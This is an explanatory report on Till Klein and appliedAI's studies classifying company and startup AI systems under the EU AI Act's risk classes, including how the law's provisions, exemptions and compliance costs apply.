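# Till Klein and appliedAI on risk classification and compliance under the EU AI Act

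## Till Klein, appliedAI and the AI Act's risk classes

Till Klein is Head of AI Regulation at the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit organisation in Munich that promotes trustworthy AI. He studies the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Between 2022 and 2026 he co-wrote three studies of how the law affects companies: a survey of startups and investors, a classification of 106 company AI systems, and a classification of 628 German AI startups. All three address the same practical problem, which is that a company must know its system's risk class to know what the AI Act requires of it, and the class can be hard to determine.

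### Klein's career

Klein trained as an industrial engineer. Before moving into AI, he worked in regulatory affairs for medical devices, served as a lead auditor for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and was head of quality in Intel's drone division, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Dr. Till Klein Speakerprofil*. Work on medical devices is good preparation for the AI Act because manufacturers have to show that a device meets legal requirements before they sell it, and the Act extends that procedure to high-risk AI. Klein presents the Act as a product safety regulation in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *AI Act Kompakt* (2025), his training slides for the Munich chamber of commerce.

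His doctorate, from Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, was on collaboration networks in technology transfer. Klein (2018), in *Dynamic determinants of innovation networks along the technology life cycle*, used patent data and a model of network evolution to study what leads inventors to work together as a technology develops. He found that geographic and social proximity affected new collaborations differently from place to place, while organisational proximity mattered equally everywhere and at every stage. Neither of his degrees is in law. The training slides carry a disclaimer that the Institute gives no legal advice and approaches the Act from a practical perspective, and the classification studies are likewise best treated as careful readings by practitioners.

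Klein was Team Lead for Trustworthy AI at appliedAI when the AI Act was still "upcoming", according to the OECD's *Till Klein*, an undated expert profile. By March 2023 he was Head of Trustworthy AI, the title given for him in appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), the study of 106 company systems that he co-wrote. By 2024 he had moved to the appliedAI Institute for Europe as Head of AI Regulation, according to the OECD's *Till Klein*, a speaker biography for that year's summit of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. He held the same post in 2026, when he co-wrote the Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the study of 628 startups. He also manages the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, a two-year programme that helps startups, smaller companies and public bodies in Bavaria comply with the law.

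The older OECD profile lists him as a member of ONE AI, the organisation's network of AI experts, and of two of its groups, one on AI incidents and the other on AI risk and accountability. A later conference biography, AIDAQ's *Dr Till Klein*, still describes him as an active member of the OECD and Global Partnership networks.

### Two organisations with one name

The appliedAI Initiative began in 2017 to speed up the use of AI in European industry. Its company, appliedAI Initiative GmbH, is a joint venture of UnternehmerTUM, a Munich centre for entrepreneurship, and IPAI, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn. It works with partner companies and sells them services and programmes for adopting AI. In 2023 it employed more than 80 people and was also developing a risk classification tool and technical infrastructure for compliance with the AI Act. The German economics ministry funded the project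 that produced the library of AI systems used in the 2023 study.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe is the Initiative's non-profit subsidiary, founded in 2022. According to its 2025 training slides, it is "100%" funded by KI-Stiftung Heilbronn, a non-profit foundation company. That presumably refers to its basic budget, because the Bavarian State Ministry of Digital Affairs pays for the Accelerator, whose work included the 2026 startup study. The Institute and the Initiative are legally separate, but their leadership overlaps. Andreas Liebl, who wrote a foreword to the 2023 study as managing director of appliedAI, also heads the Institute with Frauke Goll.

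The appliedAI Initiative and the appliedAI Institute both have an interest in how the law turns out. In a foreword for appliedAI, Liebl endorses the aim of trustworthy AI but warns that the Act means extra effort for European industry and "a systemic disadvantage" in global competition. The Initiative's partners are the kind of companies that would bear the costs, so it has reason to want narrow and clear rules. It also sells help with compliance, and demand for that help grows with the difficulty of the rules. The Institute runs an Accelerator to cut the cost and time of compliance, so evidence of a heavy burden strengthens the case for funding it. Readers can partly check whether these interests influenced the 2023 results, because appliedAI put its classifications in a public database.

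### The risk classes

Most duties under the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider designs it for. If a company builds the same language model into one tool that drafts advertisements and another that ranks job applicants, the second is likely to be high-risk and the first is not. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products, have separate rules. Classifying a system starts with checking whether it is prohibited, then moves through the lower risk classes.

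**Prohibited uses.** Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
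- biometric categorisation to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added the last one. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and covers more than purpose-built "nudification" apps. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also prohibits providers from marketing a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

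**High-risk products.** Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Annex I has two sections, and the AI Act applies differently to each. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For those in Section B, such as aircraft, cars and trains, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and each sector's rules have to incorporate the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Manufacturers of AI-enabled machines will therefore find their AI requirements mainly in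 the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission has to amend to include them.

Much depends on whether a part is a "safety component", meaning that it performs a safety function or that its failure endangers people or property. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the first test, so that a part performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, performance optimisation or quality control no longer count. But the legislators kept the failure test and gave it priority over this exclusion. Software that adjusts a lift's speed to save energy would still count as a safety component if a malfunction could endanger passengers.

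**High-risk uses.** The second route, in Article 6(2), covers systems for sensitive purposes, whether or not they are part of a regulated product. Annex III groups these purposes into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is covered only if it serves a use that the annex specifies, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or judging whether a person should get a loan.

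Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk. Klein's 2025 slides for the appliedAI Institute for Europe list the four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

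Klein illustrates the last ground with software that allocates workers, machines and materials on a building site. Since it assigns work to people, it may fall under the employment heading of Annex III. He suggests having the software only recommend an allocation, which a person must then check and approve. This design could exempt the software from the high-risk class, but only if the person really checks the recommendation. The exemption does not apply to any Annex III system that profiles individuals, so a version that ranked workers by past performance would probably remain high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

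Lawmakers added this exemption late in the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft did not contain it, and the 2023 study of company systems could not apply it in its final form. The Commission did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until May 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

**Transparency obligations.** Article 50 imposes lighter duties on both the companies that develop AI and those that use it. Developers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Organisations that use AI must tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. There are exceptions,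 for instance for law enforcement and for texts under editorial control.

These transparency obligations can apply on top of the high-risk requirements. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could face both. For that reason, appliedAI did not treat transparency as a separate class in 2023, whereas the 2026 startup study does. Any comparison of the two sets of results has to allow for this change, because a "low-risk" system in the earlier study may have transparency obligations.

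The remaining systems are low-risk. One of Klein's examples is a camera that spots burnt biscuits on a production line. The Act recommends voluntary good practice for such systems but requires almost nothing specific, apart from a general duty on companies to support AI literacy among their staff. Other laws, such as those on data protection and product liability, still apply.

Some of these provisions changed number between the drafts and the final law, which can confuse readers of the earlier studies. The list of product laws was Annex II in the drafts and is now Annex I. The transparency obligations moved from Article 52 to Article 50. Annex III and Articles 5 and 6 kept their numbers.

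### Why the class matters

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and most of those duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The provider must also give users adequate instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Before the system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Providers of most Annex III systems do this check themselves; among those uses, only biometric systems can require an outside body.

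Compliance can be expensive for a small company. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 study for the Commission in which Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. Those figures predate the final law, and the Institute cautions that costs are hard to estimate and depend heavily on the type of conformity assessment.

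A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, has fewer duties than a provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The roles can overlap or change. A company that repurposes a low-risk system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then give the company information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

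None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

### The 5–15% assumption

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its impact assessment estimated that "5% to 15% of all AI applications" would be high-risk (p. 69, as quoted by the appliedAI Institute for Europe). The share matters because most of the law's costs arise from high-risk systems. If it is twice as large as the Commission assumed, many more companies will need documentation, assessments and advice, and the authorities will have many more systems to supervise. Klein and his co-authors use the estimate as their benchmark in both classification studies.

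The Commission's estimate counts applications across the whole economy under the rules it proposed in 2021, which lacked the final law's exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. The 2023 study uses a similar unit, individual AI systems, but draws them only from general business functions such as marketing, finance and human resources. The 2026 study counts startups and classes each one by its riskiest use case. A startup with four products, one of which screens job applicants, would therefore count as high-risk even though only a quarter of its applications are. So even if the Commission was right about applications, the share of companies with at least one high-risk application could be well above 15%.

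## The 2023 classification of 106 company AI systems

In March 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, appliedAI published a study in which Klein and Andreas Liebl tried to assign 106 company AI systems to the draft law's risk classes. They could not tell whether 42 of the systems were high-risk. Their reasons are the most useful part of the study, because much of the wording they struggled with is still in the law.

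### How the authors classified the systems

The systems came from appliedAI's public library of AI use cases. Each entry describes a company's situation, the business problem, the system and its users, with links to background material. The examples came from public sources, and many read like customer success stories. The authors had compiled the list without the AI Act in mind, so they did not choose the cases to make the law look unclear.

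appliedAI and several partner companies had turned the draft law into four questions, which the authors asked of each system in order:

1. Is it an AI system as the regulation defines the term?
2. Does it fall within the regulation's scope?
3. Is it prohibited?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

Most of the work went into the fourth question, which required comparing each description with the product laws in what is now Annex I and the sensitive uses in Annex III. When the comparison gave no clear answer, the reason was recorded.

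The authors classified the systems mainly under the Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act. They also consulted the amendments proposed in Parliament in April 2022 and the Council's position of November 2022, and noted some cases where a later text would change the result. Lawyers and experts from the EU institutions reviewed the study.

### Results

The authors judged 19 systems high-risk and 44 low-risk, and found 42 unclear. They marked the remaining one as possibly prohibited. It was a security system at the airport in Oakland, California, that scans people for weapons and uses facial recognition. Exceptions to the ban might have applied, but the description didn't include enough detail to tell.

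The table gives the results by business function. Its last column shows what the high-risk share would be if none of the unclear systems were high-risk, and if all of them were.

| Function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Total | Possible high-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 90–100% |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 30–100% |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 29–57% |
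| IT and security* | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 18–73% |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 10–60% |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0–55% |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0–56% |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0–56% |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0–25% |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 0–7% |
| **All** | **19** | **42** | **44** | **106** | **18–58%** |

*Includes the possibly prohibited system.

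Even the lower figure of 18% is slightly above the Commission's 5–15% assumption. The upper figure of 58% adds all 42 unclear systems to the 19 high-risk ones. The range reflects different possible readings of a few phrases in the law, not a margin of error.

The rules are clearest for human resources and marketing. Annex III lists recruitment and staff evaluation, which is what much HR software does. One system in the sample builds personality profiles of job applicants from one-minute videos. Marketing tools mostly do things the annex does not mention, such as tracking what people post about a brand of cider. In accounting and finance, by contrast, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

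appliedAI expected this uncertainty to hold back investment. It compared the shares with a survey by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, of where companies wanted to use AI. If every unclear system were high-risk, only marketing and purchasing would have both strong interest from companies and mostly low-risk systems. This is a forecast, and appliedAI acknowledges that its 50% dividing line is hypothetical.

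### Where the doubts came from

Four parts of the law account for 35 of the 42 unclear cases: law enforcement (13), product safety (12), critical infrastructure (5) and employment (5). The other seven fall under justice, education and essential services.

The final Act resolves some of the questions raised in the 2023 paper. The European Commission addressed others in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026. In the introduction, the European Commission (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The final version appears not to have been published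 by early December.

### Law enforcement

Most of the 13 systems under the law enforcement heading belonged to companies' finance, security and legal departments. The 2021 draft of the Act covered AI used by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". Banks must by law look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that does so is acting on the state's behalf. It had the same doubt about a tool that helps Deloitte's auditors spot risks and one that checks expense claims at Electrolux.

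appliedAI did not apply this doubt consistently. System 107 monitors bank transactions in real time and flags suspicious ones for compliance staff. appliedAI classified it as high-risk because its purpose is to assess whether someone has committed an offence. System 108 also screens payments for fraud and money laundering and flags suspicious ones for human review, but appliedAI classified it as unclear because of the words "on behalf of". Those words matter equally for both systems, and nothing in the two descriptions justifies the different labels.

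The European Commission now says fairly firmly that a private company acts on an authority's behalf only if the authority delegates an activity to it or asks for its help in specific cases. A company that acts voluntarily, or to meet its own legal obligations, acts on its own behalf. The Commission's example is an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because EU law requires it to. On this reading, neither fraud system is high-risk under the law enforcement heading. A bank that ran its software at the request of the police in a particular investigation might still be covered.

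The authors also wanted a definition of "criminal offence". The Commission treats it as a concept of EU law and excludes administrative offences. A country's own label is not decisive because courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, so borderline cases will still need a lawyer.

Another question was when a document becomes "evidence", for example if software searches contracts for deadlines long before anyone sues. This matters less for private firms now, because a company reviewing its own contracts or a law firm searching files for its client is not normally working on behalf of the police or a court.

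### Product safety

The doubt here was usually about whether an AI system is a "safety component" of a regulated product. In one case, trackside cameras photograph passing freight trains, and software finds damaged parts, sorts the damage into seven types and alerts the maintenance team. If the software misses a serious defect, an accident could follow. But the cameras are not part of the train, and the authors did not know where the law draws the boundary of the product.

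The European Commission's draft guidelines give reasons both for and against treating the cameras as safety components. The Commission counts the detection of worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could hurt someone, which suggests the cameras qualify. But it also expects a safety component to be part of a regulated product, or intended to be part of one. Trackside cameras might belong to the rail system as a whole, but the Commission's only rail example is equipment on board a train.

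The answer would have limited practical effect. Rail is in Section B of Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to it directly. appliedAI pointed this out in 2023, but still counted the system towards the 58%.

The authors worried that standards for cars, lifts and medical devices define safety components differently, but only the AI Act's own definition counts for classification under the Act. Software alone can qualify, even when supplied as an update or a remote service. A component must also be part of the product, which seems to exclude the software General Motors used to design a seat bracket, since that software is not in the car.

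The effect of backup systems is harder to settle. Linde, an industrial gas company, uses AI to adjust the compressors, pumps and valves of a gas plant to save energy. The authors asked whether such a system is still a safety component if other equipment would take over when it failed.

The European Commission discusses a similar case, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Effective backups should therefore affect the classification, but the result depends on how each product is engineered.

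### Critical infrastructure

The authors did not know whether to use a national or a European definition of critical infrastructure, and they used the German one, which sets thresholds by type of facility, such as 500,000 users for an intelligent transport system. The final Act adopts the definition in the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. The European Commission interprets this narrowly, treating a system as high-risk under this heading only if it is meant for an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

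The final Act's recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. This removes two of the unclear systems from this heading, one that detects cyberattacks and one that looks for weaknesses in companies' networks. The exclusion does not apply to regulated products. Software that protects connected insulin pumps from hackers could still be a safety component, because its failure might endanger patients.

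Two more of the five cases involved delivery vehicles. Linde uses AI to predict hazards on its truck routes, and Amazon uses cameras that warn drivers who speed or fail to stop. Neither company is a road authority or traffic-system operator, so under the Commission's interpretation these systems are not critical infrastructure.

Amazon's cameras record unsafe driving for the company to review. The employment section of Annex III includes systems that monitor workers' behaviour, as it already did in the 2021 draft. The authors did not discuss whether this covers the cameras. The Commission exempts monitoring done purely for safety, but if Amazon also used the footage to judge its drivers, the system would probably be high-risk.

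Maintenance software is still hard to classify. The European Commission lists detecting worn infrastructure parts as a safety function, yet it does not class predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines as high-risk because, it reasons, other safeguards would still work. Its examples for electricity grids are also hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not when it only flags something for a human operator to check.

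Suppliers also may not know which of their customers a government has identified as critical. The Commission suggests that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that customers can demand compliance without explaining why.

### Employment

The oddest unclear case is a recipe chatbot that the food brand Maggi offers through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It suggests dishes from a collection of 2,500 recipes and explains things like how to peel a pineapple. Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behavior or personal traits or characteristics". The chatbot adapts to a person's tastes and tells them what to do, so the authors felt unable to rule out a high-risk classification.

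This was overcautious even in 2023. The phrase appears under the heading of employment and worker management, but the chatbot serves people cooking at home. Later in the study, the authors conclude that such a chatbot is probably not high-risk, because ignoring a recipe harms nobody, but they still left it among the 42.

The European Commission considers how task allocation affects workers' careers, income and rights. It also considers whether the software relies on personal factors, such as punctuality or performance ratings, or on neutral ones, such as availability, location or a forklift licence. Suggestions do not count if workers can ignore them without penalty.

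Two other unclear systems get different classifications under this test. Linde's delivery planner sets drivers' routes using pubs' buying habits rather than information about the drivers, so it should fall outside the high-risk category. Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, uses AI to send each call to the agent who performs best on that kind of request. This system is probably high-risk if it bases the choice on individual performance.

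The classification of AI for staff training is less settled. The European Commission doesn't count feedback on voluntary courses as high-risk if only the employee sees it, but it does count assessments that inform decisions on promotion, pay or continued employment. IBM's learning platform recommends courses and shows employees which skills they need for the company's most attractive jobs. Its risk class would depend on whether managers use the results.

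### How far the figures hold

The study cannot show what share of AI in Europe is high-risk. The sample leaves out AI made for public services and for particular industries, such as medicine and aviation, and it includes some systems used outside Europe. appliedAI says the results are not representative of all AI applications.

The 40% of unclear cases also combine doubts about the law with doubts caused by missing facts, and the study does not separate the two. Fuller descriptions might have reduced the number, as appliedAI accepts. A company classifying its own product would know much more about it, so the figure probably overstates the doubt a well-informed provider would have faced.

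The two ends of the range rest on different expectations about the unclear cases. The authors report that, in their discussions with the European institutions, most of these cases looked likely to be low-risk, but they give no names, numbers or case-by-case judgements. The 58% reflects their assumption that cautious companies would treat an unclear system as high-risk, so it is better read as a forecast of how companies might behave than as an estimate of how many systems the law classes as high-risk.

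The later rules mostly support the officials. The study describes 17 of the 42 unclear systems in detail. Applying the final Act and the draft guidelines roughly, ten of these would probably not be high-risk, including the chatbot, the fraud detector and both cybersecurity tools. Two, the call routing and Amazon's cameras, probably would be. The other five depend on facts missing from the descriptions. The 17 were chosen as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for the other 25.

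The true share of high-risk systems could also be lower than 18%. Of the five high-risk systems that the study describes, only the video interview software is clearly high-risk today. The anti-money-laundering software is not, because a bank acts on its own behalf, and a tool that detects cyberattacks falls under the cybersecurity exclusion. A credit-risk tool is high-risk only if it assesses individuals as well as companies. The fifth entry mixes up a financial firm's voice authentication with a shopping platform's search function, and the final Act exempts systems that only confirm a person's identity.

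In another 2023 study, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Marc Hauer, Tobias Krafft and colleagues classified AI products and projects listed by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. Working with specialists in computer science and law, they estimated that the April 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of the systems and leave the rest low-risk. Like appliedAI, they often found it unclear whether a provision applied, and they warned that the list was not representative. Their 30% is not directly comparable with appliedAI's 18%, because the law can regulate a system without classing it as high-risk, for instance by requiring transparency.

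Later research suggests that classification remained difficult under the Act's final text. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that leads users through the Act's classification rules. Its questions resemble appliedAI's four but also cover the Article 6(3) exemption and the transparency obligations. They tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. Eleven each classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble with legal definitions and the scope of the law, but clear explanations and practical examples helped them considerably. The study predates the Commission's draft guidelines, which contain many such examples.

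## AI startups: the 2022 survey and the 2026 classification

In appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which Klein wrote with Andreas Liebl, about 33% of 113 startups expected their main product to be high-risk. For the 2026 study, Klein and three colleagues at the appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed 628 German startups themselves and classified 25% of those they could classify as high-risk. Both shares are well above the Commission's assumption of 5–15%, but much of the gap in the later study may come from how Klein and his colleagues counted.

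### What startups and investors expected

The survey ran from mid-October to mid-November 2022 in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each company chose a risk class for its flagship product, with the draft law's annexes as a reference. Of these companies, 33% chose high-risk and about 15% were unsure. appliedAI therefore reported a range of 33–50%, with the upper end counting every unsure company as high-risk.

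About 51% expected the Act to slow their AI development, and some 16% expected it to help their business. The survey report has two figures for companies that were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, 16% in the summary and around 12% in the body. appliedAI does not explain the difference, but one figure may be a share of companies and the other a share of answers. The 113 companies could tick several answers and apparently gave 142 in total, so seventeen or eighteen answers would be 12–13% of the answers but 15–16% of the companies. If the 12% is a share of answers, the 51% may be too.

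One interviewed startup was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients. Most of the burden it could quantify came from existing law. Certification under medical device law would cost €300,000 to €400,000, and the company would wait about a year for an assessment. It could not estimate what the AI Act would add, and was seriously considering dropping high-risk work in favour of AI for music and other creative arts.

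The investors were more pessimistic than the startups. Of the 15 venture capital firms, 73% (which would be 11) expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. Klein told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) that a couple of firms planned to invest more in European AI startups, but that most would turn to other kinds of startup in Europe or to AI companies elsewhere. The investors' most common response to the risk classes was to favour low-risk applications. Klein also reported that some startups saw an advantage in the rules, for instance because they could market their product as particularly explainable.

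Herman Kienhuis, managing partner of the AI-focused fund Curiosity, disagreed with the pessimists. He told Science|Business that his fund was "not shying away from high-risk applications" and that compliance could become a selling point. He expected rules on fair and safe AI to increase trust and adoption. The survey covered only 15 firms, so a few more investors who shared his view would have changed the result noticeably.

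### Who answered, and what they knew

appliedAI distributed the questionnaire through national AI initiatives and industry associations, according to appliedAI's slides on the survey. Several of these bodies were campaigning for lighter rules, and their representatives supplied alarmed comments for the published report. Companies that expected trouble from the Act had more reason to respond than companies it would barely touch. appliedAI gives no response rate, but acknowledges that the sample covers only a fraction of Europe's AI startups, which one count from 2019 put at 1,600 including the UK.

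Only 65% of the startups had familiarised themselves with the Act before the survey. The share was highest in the Netherlands, at 89%, followed by Germany at 80%. Poland had the lowest share, but the figure is not given. Among investors, 60% had familiarised themselves with the Act, but only superficially. appliedAI did not check whether respondents had read the annexes correctly. appliedAI itself found this hard a few months later with 106 systems.

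The investors' questionnaire may also have influenced their answers. Before answering questions about competitiveness and their own plans, investors read a description of the Act's costs and benefits and a statement that about 38% of startups had said they would be high-risk and another 17% that they might be. Those figures are higher than the ones appliedAI published. The survey is useful for gauging the mood in late 2022, but it is weak evidence of how many products the law would cover.

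### How the 2026 study worked

The startups came from the Institute's own 2024 list of German AI startups. Companies can apply to join the list or be nominated by partners, mainly venture capital firms and technology companies. To qualify, a company must have its headquarters in Germany, employ at least two full-time staff, and either have AI at the core of its business or use it significantly. The City of Munich reports that the Institute and its partners examined more than 1,000 startups and listed over 680, so the list is only a selection of German AI startups.

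The appliedAI Institute for Europe began with 687 listed startups and reports removing 69 that had closed, been sold, moved abroad or let their websites lapse. That would leave 618, not the 628 it reports. Since 69 is also the number of startups it could not classify, one of the figures may be an error.

An OpenAI model with web search then read the startups' websites and described 2,451 uses of AI, about four per startup. For each use, it recorded details such as the intended purpose, the sector, the degree of autonomy and the effect on individuals.

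Five language models classified every use separately: ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinker and Mistral Large. Each received a description of the use and a prompt that set out the Act's rules, and returned one of seven labels with a justification. The most common label became the final classification, and a tie went to the less serious class.

Two human reviewers then checked the results independently. If both accepted a label, it stood; otherwise they discussed the case and settled on the "most reasonable" class. The procedure was fairly light because the goal was an exploratory map, not a legal ruling on each company.

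### Results

The reviewers left 69 startups unresolved, usually because the websites lacked a decisive detail. One sells software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Another offers an agent that scans the news. The reviewers could not tell whether the agent writes its own text, which would bring transparency obligations, or only finds articles.

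Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency obligations and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None had a prohibited use. If the unresolved startups are included, the high-risk share ranges from 23% if none of them are high-risk to 34% if all of them are. The upper figure is too high because some of them, such as the news agent, were never candidates for the high-risk class.

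High-risk startups were concentrated in health, in transport and among companies that sell to every industry, such as makers of recruitment software. The study inconsistently describes business operations both as an area where high-risk startups were concentrated and as a mostly low-risk function. Of 111 startups working on generative AI, 14 were high-risk and 66 had transparency obligations.

The reviewers changed the models' results considerably, as a comparison of the labels before and after review shows:

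| Final class | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency | Models: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency obligations | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| **Total** | **197** | **142** | **220** | **559** |

The models had labelled 197 startups, or 35%, as high-risk. The reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class, keeping only 72% of the high-risk labels. Across all startups they kept 89.6% of the labels, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe reports as the accuracy.

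Part of this excess comes from the method, which gives each startup the class of its riskiest use. If one of a startup's four uses is wrongly classified as high-risk, the whole company is classified as high-risk.

The two zeros in the top row are more puzzling, because they mean the reviewers never moved a startup up into the high-risk class. The models may have missed nothing, but the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, which makes it easier to agree. They may also have checked only one use per startup, because the annex describes a review of "600-plus use cases" rather than 2,451. In that case, nobody would have checked a high-risk use that the models had wrongly classed as harmless. The 89.6% therefore measures agreement between the models and people who had read the models' answers, and an independent review might have produced a different figure.

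The high-risk share in the 2026 classification is lower than the 33% in the 2022 survey, although its method should produce a higher one. The survey asked about one flagship product, whereas the classification used the highest-risk of several uses. Startups may have overestimated their own risk in the survey, worried companies may have been more likely to answer, or the 2022 draft of the Act may have covered more products. The two samples also differ in country and year, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

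### Testing the 5–15% assumption

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups". This is reasonable as a statement about companies, since about a quarter of the startups classified have at least one use that looks high-risk. But the Commission counted applications, and the share of companies does not show that its estimate was wrong.

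The startups had an average of 3.9 uses each. If every startup had exactly that number, and each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93^3.9), almost exactly the share in the study. On the same assumptions, the Commission's 5% would make 18% of startups high-risk, and its 15% would make 47%.

A startup with one high-risk use is probably more likely to have others. A company whose software sorts CVs may well also sell a tool that scores interviews, and both would be high-risk. The more high-risk uses each of these startups has, the higher the share of applications that are high-risk, even if the share of startups stays at 25%. If each of the 142 startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of applications would be high-risk. If every startup's uses all fell into one class, the share would be about 25%, far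 above the Commission's range. The models labelled all 2,451 uses, so the Institute could narrow the 6–25% range by publishing the results for each use, ideally after human review.

The authors did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, because the Commission had not yet published guidance on it. The Commission's 2021 estimate of 5–15% predates the exemption, so leaving it out makes the comparison fairer. But it also means that 25.4% probably overstates the share of startups that are high-risk under current law. The overstatement may be modest, because the Commission's draft guidelines limit the exemption. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under these guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and a provider cannot claim the exemption for one component of a larger AI system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

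A later change to the law, the Digital Omnibus, supports the same conclusion. The Institute expected it not to materially affect the results, reasoning that it changed deadlines and not classification rules. But the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. This could take some of the Annex I startups out of the high-risk class.

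High-risk startups can also face different duties under the Act. Some of the transport companies work on autonomous driving, and cars are in Section B of Annex I, where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The authors did not break down the Annex I cases by product law, so it is unclear how many of the 142 startups would face the Act's full set of duties.

### What compliance would cost

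The Institute's figure for first-year costs, €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a 50-person company, is based on little evidence. It comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Renda and colleagues relied largely on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. He described what a medical device company with 100 employees would pay.

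Cobbaert estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get one product assessed. Running the system would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly the salary of one full-time employee. To adapt this to smaller companies, the researchers assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs were fixed and the other half rose with staff numbers. A 50-person company that already had a quality system would pay €159,000 to €202,000.

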